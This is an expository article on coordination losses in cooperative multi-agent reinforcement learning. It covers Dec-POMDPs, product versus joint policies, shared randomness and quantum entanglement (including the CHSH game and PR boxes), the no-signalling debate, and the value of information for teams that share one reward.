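# Coordination lost when jointly trained agents act from local observations

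## Training together and acting apart: the model and its terms

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Developers usually train the agents together, with everyone's information pooled, and then run each agent on only what it can see itself. The team can lose some of its coordination in the switch. For example, two agents that cannot communicate must each open one of two doors, and the team earns one point if both open the same door and nothing otherwise. In pooled training, (left, left) earns the same reward as (right, right). If training leaves both agents with a fixed habit of opening the left door, they earn the point every time, but if it leaves them indifferent and each tosses its own coin, they open different doors half the time. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing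 engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call this mismatch the Pareto-selection problem, in which several joint policies are optimal but a mixture of their parts may not be.

### The Dec-POMDP

The usual model for such problems is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It came out of complexity research: Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2000, defined it in order to find out how hard decentralized planning is. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives it nine parts, which in common notation are ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

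- I, a finite set of n agents.
- S, the states of the environment, with a probability distribution b₀ over the first state.
- Aᵢ, the actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ).
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a moves the environment from state s to state s′.
- R(s, a), the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Ωᵢ, the observations that agent i can receive.
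- O(a, s′, o), the probability that the agents receive observations o = (o₁, …, oₙ) after joint action a has led to state s′.
- H, the horizon, or number of steps, and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Most problems use only one of these two.

At each step, all the agents act simultaneously, the state changes, each agent receives its own observation, and the team receives its reward. The agents do not use the reward while they run. As Amato points out, the learning algorithm needs the reward to compare policies, so it can use quite different information from what the agents use.

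The door game is a Dec-POMDP with one state, one step and nothing to observe. A well-known benchmark, Dec-Tiger, adds information to it. In the version that *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) describes, one door hides a treasure and the other a tiger, and each agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen for a small penalty. When both agents listen, each hears the tiger behind one of the doors and has a 15% chance of hearing it behind the wrong one. Opening the tiger's door brings a severe penalty. The treasure is worth more if both agents open its door at the same time. As soon as either agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

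Each agent acts only on its local history, written hᵢ, which contains the observations it has received and the actions it has taken so far. After two rounds of listening, one agent's history might be (listen, hear left, listen, hear left). The history includes the agent's own actions because an agent that randomizes cannot always infer them from its observations. An agent that has heard the tiger on the left once should put the chance of "left" at 85%. If the errors are independent, hearing it there twice raises the chance to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%. A controller that received both agents' observations could reach the same 97% after a single round. In 25.5% of first rounds, the separate agents hear the tiger on different sides, and neither can tell when this has happened.

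### Joint policies and product policies

A joint policy π(a | h) gives the probability of every joint action a for every combination of local histories h = (h₁, …, hₙ). Under such a rule agent 1's action may depend on what agent 2 saw, and the two actions may go together in any pattern. Agents that act apart have less freedom. Each has a local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) and draws its own action from it, independently of the others, and between them they produce a product policy, also called a factorized policy:

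π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ) = ∏ᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) note in *Action-Graph Policies* that product policies form a strict subset of all joint policies. Counting free probabilities gives an idea of how much smaller the subset is. For fixed histories, ten agents with two actions each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint actions, so a joint policy has 1,023 free probabilities, while a product policy has ten.

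The doors show one thing that the subset leaves out. Suppose the team wants (left, left) half the time and (right, right) the other half, perhaps because an opponent could exploit a fixed habit. Let agent 1 open the left door with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, each drawing on its own. The mixture then requires

- pq = 1/2, for (left, left);
- (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2, for (right, right);
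- p(1 − q) = 0, for (left, right);
- (1 − p)q = 0, for (right, left).

The third line forces p = 0 or q = 1. If p = 0, then pq is 0 and the first line fails. If q = 1, then (1 − p)(1 − q) is 0 and the second line fails, so no choice of p and q works. Setting p = q = 1/2 matches each agent's individual behavior in the mixture, since each opens the left door half the time, but it gives all four pairs a probability of 1/4, and two of those pairs are mismatches. The team can play either half of the mixture by itself. For example, with p = q = 1 it plays (left, left) every time.

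The same arithmetic applies to robot navigation. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) puts two agents at opposite ends of a corridor one cell wide and has them swap ends. One must wait while the other goes, and either can go first. If each agent has correctly learned that it goes first half the time, and the two choose independently, they collide with probability 1/4 and both stand still with probability 1/4.

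A product policy allows agents to behave differently from one another, so it is less restrictive than it may look. Gupta and colleagues consider five drones, exactly two of which must climb to relay communications. If every drone climbs with the same probability, the best value is 2/5, and exactly two drones then climb with probability 0.3456. They present this as the most that independent policies can achieve. But the team can also use a product policy that assigns drones 1 and 2 to climb and the other three to stay low, with every agent's choice certain, and this always succeeds. The limit of 0.3456 comes from making the drones identical rather than from having them act separately, and it applies when the agents run one policy and have no way to tell themselves apart.

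Papers define "joint policy" differently. Amato uses it for a set of local policies, one per agent, so every joint policy is a product policy by definition. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) uses it for a set of local policies that share one random seed, drawn at the start of the episode. Under this definition, a product policy is the special case in which each agent has its own independent seed. Gupta and colleagues use a wider definition, any distribution over joint actions given all agents' observations, which is needed to ask what is lost when agents act separately.

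### Three ways to train and run a team

Under centralized execution, one controller receives every agent's observations at run time and picks the joint action. Any single-agent learning method can then be used, with the joint history replacing the history and the joint action replacing the action. This becomes difficult as the number of joint actions grows. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, used centralized execution, with a single agent controlling all its units.

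Fully separate training is the other extreme, in which each agent learns from its own actions and observations and the team's reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. Developers must use this approach when agents have to learn during deployment, with no earlier training phase in which to pool their information.

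Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) is by far the most popular arrangement. The training algorithm may use any available information, such as all the agents' histories or a simulator's hidden state, but the trained agents act only on their local histories. Amato traces the idea to the team theory of the 1950s and 1960s, in which a planner worked out a solution for the whole team and gave each member a part. As far as he knows, nobody has formally defined CTDE. *MD-BED* (2026), which studies several experiment designers with a common goal, treats it as an information structure that leaves the choice of algorithm open. Centralization enters through the training signal, from which a designer's policy can learn that an experiment is worth running because it complements what colleagues will probably find, even though the designer never sees their results.

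Researchers differ on which methods count as CTDE. *ACPO* (2026) reserves the term for methods that use a product policy from the start of training, and calls methods that first train a joint policy and then distil it into local ones "centralized teacher with decentralized students". Amato counts both as CTDE. People often describe the Multi-Agent Transformer, a model that picks the agents' actions one after another, as a CTDE method, but Amato classes it under centralized execution because each action depends on the other agents' observations and the actions already picked. What matters for coordination is the information an agent's action can depend on at run time, and pooling information during training does not add to it.

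### Why agents act locally, and what the team gives up

The distinction matters mainly because a controller often cannot run the team. Bernstein and colleagues considered problems where communication is "costly or impossible", such as two robots pushing a box, which lose pushing time whenever they stop to exchange messages. Latency is a stricter limit for a vehicle that must brake immediately and cannot wait for a distant server to answer. Bandwidth becomes a limit as teams grow, since a controller has to take in every agent's observations, whereas an agent with a fixed local view does the same amount of computation whatever the team's size. Vyaltsev and colleagues see this as the appeal of decentralization for warehouse fleets and city-wide transport. Privacy concerns may prevent an agent from passing on what it records, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation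 Systems* (2025), a survey, counts privacy as an obstacle even to pooling data during training. Two trucks that meet at a crossroads may also belong to different firms, with no controller that both firms would accept.

Local action removes two things. An agent can no longer read another agent's observations, and the agents can no longer draw their actions together from one correlated distribution. A team can lose either and keep the other:

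| What each action depends on | Agents draw separately | Agents draw together |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own history | Product policy | Local policies that consult a shared random value |
| Every agent's history | Agents that share all observations but randomize separately | General joint policy, as under centralized execution |

Vyaltsev and colleagues attach a measure to each loss. They take an expert team and ask how closely a product policy can imitate it, in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The smallest divergence within reach is

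TC(A | X) + Σᵢ I(Aᵢ ; X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ)

Here A is the expert's joint action, Xᵢ is what agent i knows when it acts, X₋ᵢ is what the other agents know, and X is Xᵢ and X₋ᵢ together. The first term, the conditional total correlation, measures how much the agents' actions still depend on one another once X is known. The second term is a sum of mutual informations, one for each agent, that measure how much X₋ᵢ would reveal about agent i's action beyond what Xᵢ already reveals.

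Two versions of the door game show each term on its own. In the first, there is nothing to observe, and the expert picks (left, left) or (right, right) with equal probability. The total correlation is log 2, or one bit, and the information term is zero. In the second, a treasure is equally likely to be behind either door, only agent 1 sees which, and the expert always has both agents open the treasure's door. The total correlation is zero, because anyone who knows where the treasure is can predict both actions, and the information term is one bit.

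The two losses are equal by this measure, but the second does much more harm. In the first game, the agents can agree beforehand on the left door and earn the point every time. If they need the mixture itself, a coin toss that both can see restores it. In the second game, if the team scores only when both agents open the treasure's door and they act once, at the same moment, agent 2 has to guess the door. The team then scores at most half the time, even with a prior agreement or a shared coin.

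## What agents can do together without exchanging messages

If both agents can see the same coin toss, they can produce the mixture of doors that product policies leave out, without exchanging messages. *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gardiner, Romero and colleagues, 2026) sorts joint policies into five classes, each containing the one before it. In order, the classes allow agents to randomize independently, share a random value, share quantum entanglement, follow any policy that meets the no-signalling condition, or follow any joint policy.

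### Five nested classes

The narrowest class consists of the product policies, ∏ᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ). With shared randomness, all the agents also know a random value w before they act. If q(w) is the probability of each value, they can produce

π(a | h) = Σ_w q(w) ∏ᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ | w, hᵢ)

The value might come from a coin toss that everyone sees or from a seed that developers copy into each agent's software, but it must not depend on what the agents observe. A correlation device that sends each agent a different signal adds nothing to this class, because w could be the whole list of signals, with each agent reading only its own entry. (Keeping the signals private does matter when the players have different interests.)

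The shared-randomness class is the convex hull of the product policies, the set of all their weighted averages. For each shared random value w, drawn with probability q(w), the agents follow a product policy, so their overall policy is an average of product policies with weights q(w). Conversely, the agents can achieve any weighted average by using w to select which product policy to play, with probabilities equal to the weights. They can also move their private randomness into w by using w to settle in advance what each agent will do after every history. So if there are finitely many histories and actions, every policy in the class is a weighted average of deterministic product policies, in which each agent's history determines its action. The class is then a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the deterministic product policies.

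Entanglement is a relation between physical systems, such as two photons, whose measured properties can match in patterns that no shared random value reproduces. Each agent holds one of the systems and chooses how to measure it according to its own history. The team can then produce

π(a | h) = tr(ρ [M₁(a₁ | h₁) ⊗ … ⊗ Mₙ(aₙ | hₙ)])

The matrix ρ describes the joint state of the systems. Mᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the matrix for outcome aᵢ of the measurement agent i makes after history hᵢ. The matrices for all outcomes of a measurement sum to the identity matrix. The symbol ⊗ combines the separate measurements into a joint one, and the trace, tr, sums the diagonal entries of the result to give a probability. If ρ is a weighted average of states in which each system has its own state, the systems are not entangled and the formula reduces to shared randomness.

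Under the no-signalling condition, one agent's action probabilities do not depend on what another agent observed. For two agents with observations x and y and actions a and b, this means that

- Σ_b π(a, b | x, y) is the same for every y;
- Σ_a π(a, b | x, y) is the same for every x.

With more than two agents, the same condition must hold for every way of dividing them into two groups. Entangled policies satisfy it because each agent's matrices add up to the identity whatever its history, so the other agents' probabilities don't depend on that history. Agents therefore can't use entanglement to send messages at any speed.

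The widest class contains every joint policy π(a | h). In general, agents need messages or a central controller to carry one out.

### The CHSH game

The CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, shows how much each class can achieve. In the form that Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, give it, a referee sends one random bit to each of two agents, x to agent 1 and y to agent 2, with all four pairs equally likely. The agents cannot communicate. They answer with bits a and b, and they win together if

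a XOR b = x AND y

The left side is 1 when the answers differ, and the right side is 1 only when both agents see a 1. So the agents win if they give different answers when both see a 1 and the same answer otherwise. In the previous section's terms, this is a one-step Dec-POMDP with a reward of 1 for winning.

A deterministic product policy consists of four bits: agent 1's answers a₀ and a₁ to seeing 0 and 1, and agent 2's answers b₀ and b₁. To win every time, they would have to satisfy

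- a₀ XOR b₀ = 0;
- a₀ XOR b₁ = 0;
- a₁ XOR b₀ = 0;
- a₁ XOR b₁ = 1.

The XOR of all four left-hand sides is 0, because each bit appears twice and cancels, but the XOR of the right-hand sides is 1. At least one line must therefore fail, so the agents win in at most three of the four cases. They win in exactly three if both always answer 0. Every other product or shared-randomness policy is a weighted average of the 16 deterministic ones, so its chance of winning is the same weighted average of their chances and cannot exceed 3/4. A common seed does not help here for the same reason that it cannot raise the expected reward of any team whose members share one reward.

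Agents can exceed this limit if they share entangled qubits. Suppose they share two qubits, the simplest quantum systems, in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Each agent measures its own qubit at an angle of its choice and answers with the outcome. If the angles are α and β, the outcomes agree with probability cos²(α − β). Cleve and colleagues have agent 1 use the angle 0 when x = 0 and π/4 when x = 1, while agent 2 uses π/8 when y = 0 and −π/8 when y = 1. In the three cases where the answers should agree, the angles are π/8 apart, and the answers agree with probability cos²(π/8), or about 0.854. When both bits are 1, the angles are 3π/8 apart, and the answers differ with probability sin²(3π/8), which is also about 0.854. The team wins about 85.4% of the time whatever the bits are, and Boris Tsirelson's theorem shows that no entangled policy does better.

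The no-signalling condition alone would permit a perfect score. Consider the policy

π(a, b | x, y) = 1/2 if a XOR b = x AND y, and 0 otherwise

The team always wins, and the condition holds because each agent's answer, taken by itself, is a fair coin toss whatever the other agent saw. Physicists call this policy a PR box, after Popescu and Rohrlich, who showed in *Nonlocality as an axiom for quantum theory* (1995) that "superquantum" correlations can be consistent with relativity. No known physics can produce one (*Geometry of quantum correlations*, 2008). With PR boxes, two parties could compute any yes-or-no function of their combined data by exchanging a single bit, which would make communication complexity trivial.

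An unrestricted policy can also win every time. A controller that sees both bits can set a = 0 and b = x AND y, but agent 2's answer then depends on x whenever y = 1, which violates the no-signalling condition. Since no-signalling and unrestricted policies can both win the CHSH game every time, that game doesn't distinguish the two classes. The treasure game does, because when only agent 1 sees which door hides the treasure, a policy under which agent 2 always opens the right door violates the no-signalling condition.

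| Class | Best chance of winning CHSH | A policy that the next smaller class lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 3/4 | |
| Shared randomness | 3/4 | Both agents open left or both open right, with equal probability |
| Shared entanglement | about 0.854 | The measurements above |
| No-signalling | 1 | The PR box |
| Unrestricted | 1 | Agent 2 opens the door where only agent 1 saw the treasure |

Physicists usually state these limits as a score S, where the chance of winning is 1/2 + S/8. According to *Generalizations of Boxworld* (2012), S is at most 2 with shared randomness and at most 2√2 with entanglement. The PR box reaches 4, which *Generalised Probabilistic Theories* (2026) describes as the algebraic maximum.

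### Entanglement over many steps

In the CHSH game, entanglement adds about ten percentage points to the chance of winning a single round. The gain may persist or disappear over a longer task, and *Quantum advantage in decentralized control of POMDPs* (Anantharam, 2025) gives an example of each. At every step, agent 1 sees a row number from 1 to 3 and agent 2 sees a column number from 1 to 3. Agent 1 fills its row with three entries of +1 or −1 whose product is +1, and agent 2 fills its column with three such entries whose product is −1. They earn +1 if their entries match where the row and column cross, and −1 otherwise. No fixed pair of plans agrees on all nine squares, because the product of the nine entries would have to be +1 when taken by rows and −1 when taken by columns. With two fresh entangled pairs at each step, the agents agree every time.

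In Anantharam's main example, each of the nine combinations of row and column always has a probability above some δ of coming next. Agents with entanglement then earn an average of 1 per step, while agents without it earn at most 1 − 2δ, however much randomness they share. In a second example with the same rewards, the combinations follow a fixed cycle. If the starting point is random, entanglement still raises the best expected reward in the first step from 7/9 to 1. Within two more steps, however, each agent can work out the current position in the cycle from its own observations, and therefore what the other agent is seeing. From then on, policies without entanglement also earn 1 per step, so entanglement gives no long-run advantage. A one-round game can therefore overstate how much entanglement helps agents that remember past observations.

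Nobody has a general test for which problems benefit from entanglement. Deshpande and Kulkarni (2022), in *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control*, varied the information and the costs in a family of one-round problems and found that both affected whether entanglement helped. Entanglement can also change how agents behave without raising their expected payoff. Bugu (2026), in *Payoff-Free Coordination Reveals Hidden Quantum Correlation Structure*, gives an example with interchangeable agents that each choose one of M actions. With shared randomness, two such agents pick the same action with probability at least 1/M. Entanglement can lower this probability if there are fewer than 2M agents. The 1/M limit comes partly from making the agents identical, as with the drones in the previous section.

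### Learning to use entanglement

The policies so far came from people who worked them out on paper. Gardiner and colleagues had agents learn theirs by trial and error, using the fact that any joint policy can take the form

π(a | h) = Σ_u q(u | h) ∏ᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ | uᵢ, hᵢ)

Here a coordinator q draws a piece of advice uᵢ for each agent, and a local actor πᵢ chooses the agent's action from that advice and the agent's own history. The form of q determines the class of the joint policy. If q does not depend on the histories and gives every agent the same advice, the team has shared randomness. If q follows the entanglement formula, the advice consists of measurement outcomes and the team has an entangled policy. Designers can therefore build the limit on communication into q and train the coordinator and actors together. For sequential problems, they were trained with a modified version of MAPPO,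 a common multi-agent learning algorithm, with a critic that receives pooled information during training.

Training adjusts numbers freely, but the matrices of a quantum measurement must have no negative eigenvalues and must add up to the identity. Gardiner and colleagues meet these constraints with a function called QuantumSoftmax. It takes any square matrices, makes each one Hermitian (equal to its own conjugate transpose), exponentiates them, and rescales the results so that they add up to the identity. For one-by-one matrices with real entries, this is the ordinary softmax function, which neural networks use to turn scores into probabilities.

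Gardiner and colleagues trained 60 randomly initialized models on the CHSH game, 30 of them with an entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for keeping actions random. Without the bonus, three runs stuck at a win rate of 3/4, the limit for ordinary agents. With it, even the worst run achieved 99.9% of the possible gain over that limit. They suggest that the bonus steers training away from deterministic policies, where it can easily get stuck because ordinary agents can do no better. The same pattern appeared in three other games, but in one of them, where two agents on a cube-shaped graph try to meet after one move, the worst run with the bonus achieved only 41% of the possible gain. So training may not find a better policy even when one is available to the agents.

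In *Quantum Advantage in Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dahia and Szabo (2026) object that the coordinator is a shared model at run time, which would make the agents only partly separate. This seems to misread the design. In the entangled version, the coordinator's formula splits into one measurement per agent, which each agent can make on its own system. A computer evaluates the whole formula during training, but Dahia and Szabo's simulation computes joint probabilities in the same way. Their experiment is still a useful check because it includes quantum agents without entanglement. On CHSH, those agents reached about 0.75, while agents with entangled qubits approached 0.854, so the improvement came from the entanglement and not from using quantum circuits as policies.

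### The two-router experiment

Gardiner and colleagues' sequential test is a queueing problem that Ferreira da Silva and Wehner (2026) had analysed mathematically in *Entanglement improves coordination in distributed systems*. Customers arrive in pairs, one at each of two routers. Each router sees how long its own customer's request will take and sends the customer to one of two servers, without information about the other customer or the queues. A server with no customers works on a background task, and it gets disproportionately more done the longer it works without interruption. Splitting a pair between the servers shortens customers' waits but interrupts the background task more often.

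With full information, the best rule is to split a pair when

c₁x₁x₂ + c₂(x₁ + x₂)

exceeds a threshold, where x₁ and x₂ are the two service times and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Neither router can compute this alone. Ferreira da Silva and Wehner prove that the best deterministic rule for ordinary routers gives each router a cut-off, with shorter requests going to one server and longer requests to the other. Shared randomness lets the routers mix such rules. When a pair arrives on average every 1.25 mean service times, entanglement beats the best of these mixtures if the routers split between 7.5% and 32.5% of pairs. The largest gain in waiting time is about 0.073 mean service times. That is about 21% of the extra waiting that comes from not knowing the other customer's service time, and a smaller share of the total wait.

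Gardiner and colleagues used the same arrival rate and trained the routers to maximize background work while keeping the average wait below a limit. They ran the training eight times, then continued from the best result while gradually raising the limit. They compared the learned policies with two baselines calculated from queueing theory: the shortest possible wait with full communication and the shortest possible wait with shared randomness. For most levels of background work, the entangled policies produced shorter waits than the shared-randomness baseline. Because that baseline is a theoretical optimum, poor training of ordinary routers cannot explain the gain.

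The comparison depends on restrictions on the routers. They must treat the two servers symmetrically. Ferreira da Silva and Wehner argue that this does not worsen performance, since balanced routing never leads to longer waits for the same amount of background work. But Gardiner and colleagues write that it can exclude policies that would otherwise be optimal, such as favouring one server. If so, some ordinary policy outside the comparison might do better than the baseline. The routers also keep no memory and ignore the time since the last arrival, which real routers could measure and use to infer something about the queues. It is an open question whether the advantage would survive if routers had that information, and Anantharam's cycle shows that extra information can remove an advantage entirely.

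Ferreira da Silva and Wehner also simulated customers who arrive at the two routers independently. Entanglement reduced waiting by at most 5% under light load, 14% under heavy load, and 18% when arrivals came in bursts. These figures may overstate the benefit of entanglement because the ordinary routers also waited for the clock ticks that the entangled routers needed to keep their qubits in step. Ordinary routers could have decided as soon as a customer arrived.

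### What entanglement requires

All of these learning experiments simulated the quantum systems on ordinary computers. A simulation can train the policies, but it cannot replace quantum hardware in deployment, because a computer that draws both outcomes needs both agents' observations. Each deployed agent needs its own quantum system, the systems must be in the right joint state, and each agent must be able to make its chosen measurement. Agents cannot create entanglement while they are out of contact, so someone has to distribute it beforehand, and a measurement uses it up. An agent might carry a quantum memory that stores half of an entangled pair for each decision. If communication is possible but too slow, a network could instead send new entangled photons continuously through optical fibre.

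The case for using entanglement is strongest where messages would arrive too late. Ferreira da Silva and Wehner consider sites about 100 km apart, where a round trip takes up to about a millisecond but a router may have to decide within tens of microseconds. Their analysis assumes that a perfect entangled pair is ready for every decision and that the memory always gives a reading. Experimenters have created entangled pairs over fibre laid under cities, with a signal confirming each success. However, imperfect or missing pairs would reduce the gain, and Ferreira da Silva and Wehner leave the size of that reduction to later work.

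Another restriction of Gardiner and colleagues' method is that agents can use entanglement only to coordinate actions within the same time step. An agent cannot, for example, measure its half of an entangled pair now while its partner keeps the other half for a later decision. Real agents often act at different times, and Gardiner and colleagues know of no work on games in which players keep shared entanglement from one round to the next.

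### Whether no-signalling means no communication

For agents without quantum hardware, shared randomness is the limit. Researchers disagree about what lies at the other end, and in particular about whether every no-signalling policy deserves to be called communication-free. Anantharam and Borkar (2007), in *Common randomness and distributed control*, considered a natural conjecture: if neither agent's action depends on the other's observation, then some shared random value, drawn independently of the observations, must be able to produce their joint behaviour. They gave a counterexample in which each agent observes a bit and picks 0, 1 or 2. Every action has probability 1/3 whatever either agent sees, so the no-signalling condition holds, but the bits determine how the two actions match:

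| Agent 1 sees | Agent 2 sees | Agent 2's action when agent 1 picks 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 2, 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2, 1, 0 |

With shared randomness, each value of w would have to fix a plan that satisfies all four rows. Suppose the plan has agent 1 pick 0 when it sees 0. The last two rows then require agent 2 to pick 1 when it sees 1 and 2 when it sees 0. By the first row, agent 1 must pick 1 when it sees 1. But the second row then requires agent 2 to pick 0 when it sees 0, which contradicts the earlier requirement that it pick 2. Having agent 1 pick 1 or 2 when it sees 0 leads to a similar contradiction, so no plan satisfies all four rows.

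Anantharam and Borkar show a limit of shared randomness, and they seem to assume that separate agents should be allowed to use exactly the no-signalling policies. Anantharam states this explicitly in a later paper, treating the no-signalling condition as the technical meaning of acting "without access" to the other agent's observation. Gardiner and colleagues also call no-signalling policies the most general class of communication-free policies.

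Dhingra and Kulkarni (2024), in *Revisiting Common Randomness, No-signaling and Information Structure in Decentralized Control*, dispute this. They construct a policy with binary observations and answers that satisfies the no-signalling condition but wins the CHSH game with probability 5/6, which rules out shared randomness. The agents can produce it with a seed and an occasional message. The seed has three equally likely values:

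- If it is 1, agent 1 gives the opposite of the bit it saw, and agent 2 repeats its own bit.
- If it is 2, agent 1 repeats its bit, and agent 2 answers 0.
- If it is 3, agent 1 answers at random and sends both its bit and its answer to agent 2, which answers a XOR (x AND y).

A third of the time, agent 2 therefore knows exactly what agent 1 saw. The condition still holds because agent 1's random answer hides this information, making a XOR (x AND y) a fair coin toss whatever x is. Dhingra and Kulkarni also produce the same policy with a mediator that sees both observations and sends both agents a signal based on those observations. They consider this an indirect exchange of information that should count as breaking the rules.

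Entanglement cannot produce Dhingra and Kulkarni's policy without a message, even though the policy's winning rate of 5/6 is below the quantum limit of 0.854. When agent 2 sees 1, its answer always equals agent 1's if agent 1 saw 0 and always differs from it if agent 1 saw 1. In quantum theory, this would make agent 1's two measurements exact opposites of each other on the shared state. When agent 2 sees 0, the answers would then have to agree as often when agent 1 saw 0 as they differ when agent 1 saw 1. Under the policy, they agree two-thirds of the time whichever value agent 1 saw.

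Sending a message can reproduce the behaviour of some no-signalling policies, but physicists argue that this does not show the policies contain hidden communication. Two agents with a PR box, for example, could not use it to send each other anything, so *Feats, Features and Failures of the PR-box* calls it a strictly weaker resource than one bit of communication. The no-signalling condition is therefore a reasonable definition of behaviour that transmits nothing. It is too generous as a list of what separate agents can do, because nobody can build a PR box and known physics allows no correlations stronger than those from entanglement.

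The disagreement matters when judging from agents' behaviour whether they have obeyed a ban on communication. Dhingra and Kulkarni point out that the joint policy alone is not enough to show this, since agents that exchange messages can also satisfy the no-signalling condition. It is easier to show that agents have communicated. If agents without quantum hardware keep winning more than 3/4 of CHSH rounds, with fresh random bits in each round, information about those bits must be passing between them.

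## Teams with one shared reward: why the loss comes from missing information

A shared random seed does not raise the score in the CHSH game, and the same holds for a large class of teams. If the agents share one reward, care only about its expected value and remember everything they have seen, some deterministic product policy does at least as well as any policy that uses shared randomness. Such a team's loss from acting separately is therefore the value of the observations its members cannot see.

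### Why a coin adds nothing

Take a Dec-POMDP with finitely many steps, actions and observations, and write V(π) for the expected total reward of a joint policy π. As before, the agents share a random value w, drawn with probability q(w), and then follow a product policy π^w. (A team that wants a fresh coin toss at every step can make all the tosses at the start and put the whole list into w.) The environment behaves the same way whatever w is, so the team's value is an average:

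V(π) = Σ_w q(w) V(π^w)

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so at least one value w* has V(π^w*) ≥ V(π). The team therefore loses nothing if it always acts as though w* had come up.

The agents may still be randomizing privately. As in the previous section, agent 1 can instead draw its action for every local history in advance. This makes no difference to how it behaves, because local histories only grow and agent 1 meets each one at most once per episode. Each advance draw gives a complete deterministic plan d. If the other agents keep their policies π₋₁, then

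V(π₁, π₋₁) = Σ_d P(d) V(d, π₋₁)

and again some plan does at least as well as the average. Agent 1 switches to its best response, which is the plan with the highest value against the others' current policies. Agent 2 then does the same against agent 1's new plan, and so on through the team. After n replacements every agent is deterministic, and the expected reward has never fallen.

The agents have to take turns choosing a best response. In the door game, two agents that each toss their own coin earn 1/2 on average, and either door is a best response for agent 1. If agent 1 settles on the left door, agent 2's best response is also the left door, and they earn 1. If both settled at the same time, they might pick different doors and earn nothing.

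Taking turns doesn't always lead to the best policy. Suppose (right, right) earned two points and (left, left) one, and both agents started by opening the left door 90% of the time. Each would then settle on the left door and stay there, because neither could gain by changing alone. Team theorists call such a policy person-by-person optimal. But there are only finitely many deterministic product policies, so one of them is the best, and by the argument above no shared-randomness policy beats it.

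*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) proves that finite-horizon problems have an optimal deterministic policy. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (Meshram, 2021) shows that neither private nor common randomness helps a team that acts once, so the team gains nothing from a coordinator who only randomizes its members' actions. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) also finds that deterministic strategies lose nothing when agents decide what to tell one another and are penalized for each message.

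The argument relies on several assumptions:

- The agents share one reward and want to maximize its expected value. A team that cares about its worst result, or about being unpredictable, has a different objective.
- The environment is fixed. No opponent studies the team's policy and adapts to it.
- The shared random value is independent of the environment.
- Each agent remembers its whole local history.
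- The agents can agree on their policies beforehand, and those policies can differ. The drones that had to share a single policy did gain from randomizing, since identical deterministic drones would all climb or all stay low.
- No rule limits how often, on average, the agents may take an action or incur a cost.
- The randomness is of the ordinary kind. Entanglement can raise a team's score without giving it any information, as in the CHSH game.

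Finiteness is mostly a convenience. With discounting, rewards far in the future hardly count, so deterministic policies can still get arbitrarily close to the best value.

### Measuring the value of information

A central controller faces a single-agent problem, so it has an optimal deterministic plan too, which assigns one joint action to every joint history. If all the agents could see the joint history, each could look up the joint action in a copy of that plan and carry out its own part. This is why free, unlimited and noise-free communication turns a team problem into a single-agent one, as Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis (2006), in *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents*, explain. The agents would still be acting separately, with no shared coin, and they would match the controller. So for a team that meets the assumptions,

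V(controller) − V(best separate policy) = V(every agent sees everything) − V(each agent sees its own history)

where both terms on the right allow only product policies.

The right-hand side is a value of information in the sense of the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, whose book *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) compares ways of distributing information among the members of an organization. Each distribution has a highest expected reward that the team can achieve with it, and the difference between two of these rewards is the most the team should give up to move from the first distribution to the second. This difference is never negative when each member knows at least as much under the second as under the first, because members can ignore what they do not need. Players with different interests have no such guarantee, and Meshram cites a two-person game in which better information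 leads to a worse result.

Valuing one message at a time can be misleading. Suppose agent 1 sees a random bit x, agent 2 sees an independent random bit y, and the team earns a point only if both announce x XOR y.

With no channel, agent 1 knows only x. Whatever x is, the right answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so agent 1 is right half the time and the team cannot score above 1/2. The team reaches 1/2 if both agents always announce 0, since the bits match half the time. Rules that use the agents' observations can do worse. If each agent announces its own bit, both are right only when x and y are both 0, which happens a quarter of the time.

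If agent 1 sends x to agent 2, agent 2 knows the answer every time, but agent 1 has to guess, so the team still scores 1/2. The same is true if only agent 2 sends its bit. If both send their bits, the team scores 1.

| Channel | Best expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| Agent 1 to agent 2 | 1/2 |
| Agent 2 to agent 1 | 1/2 |
| Both ways | 1 |

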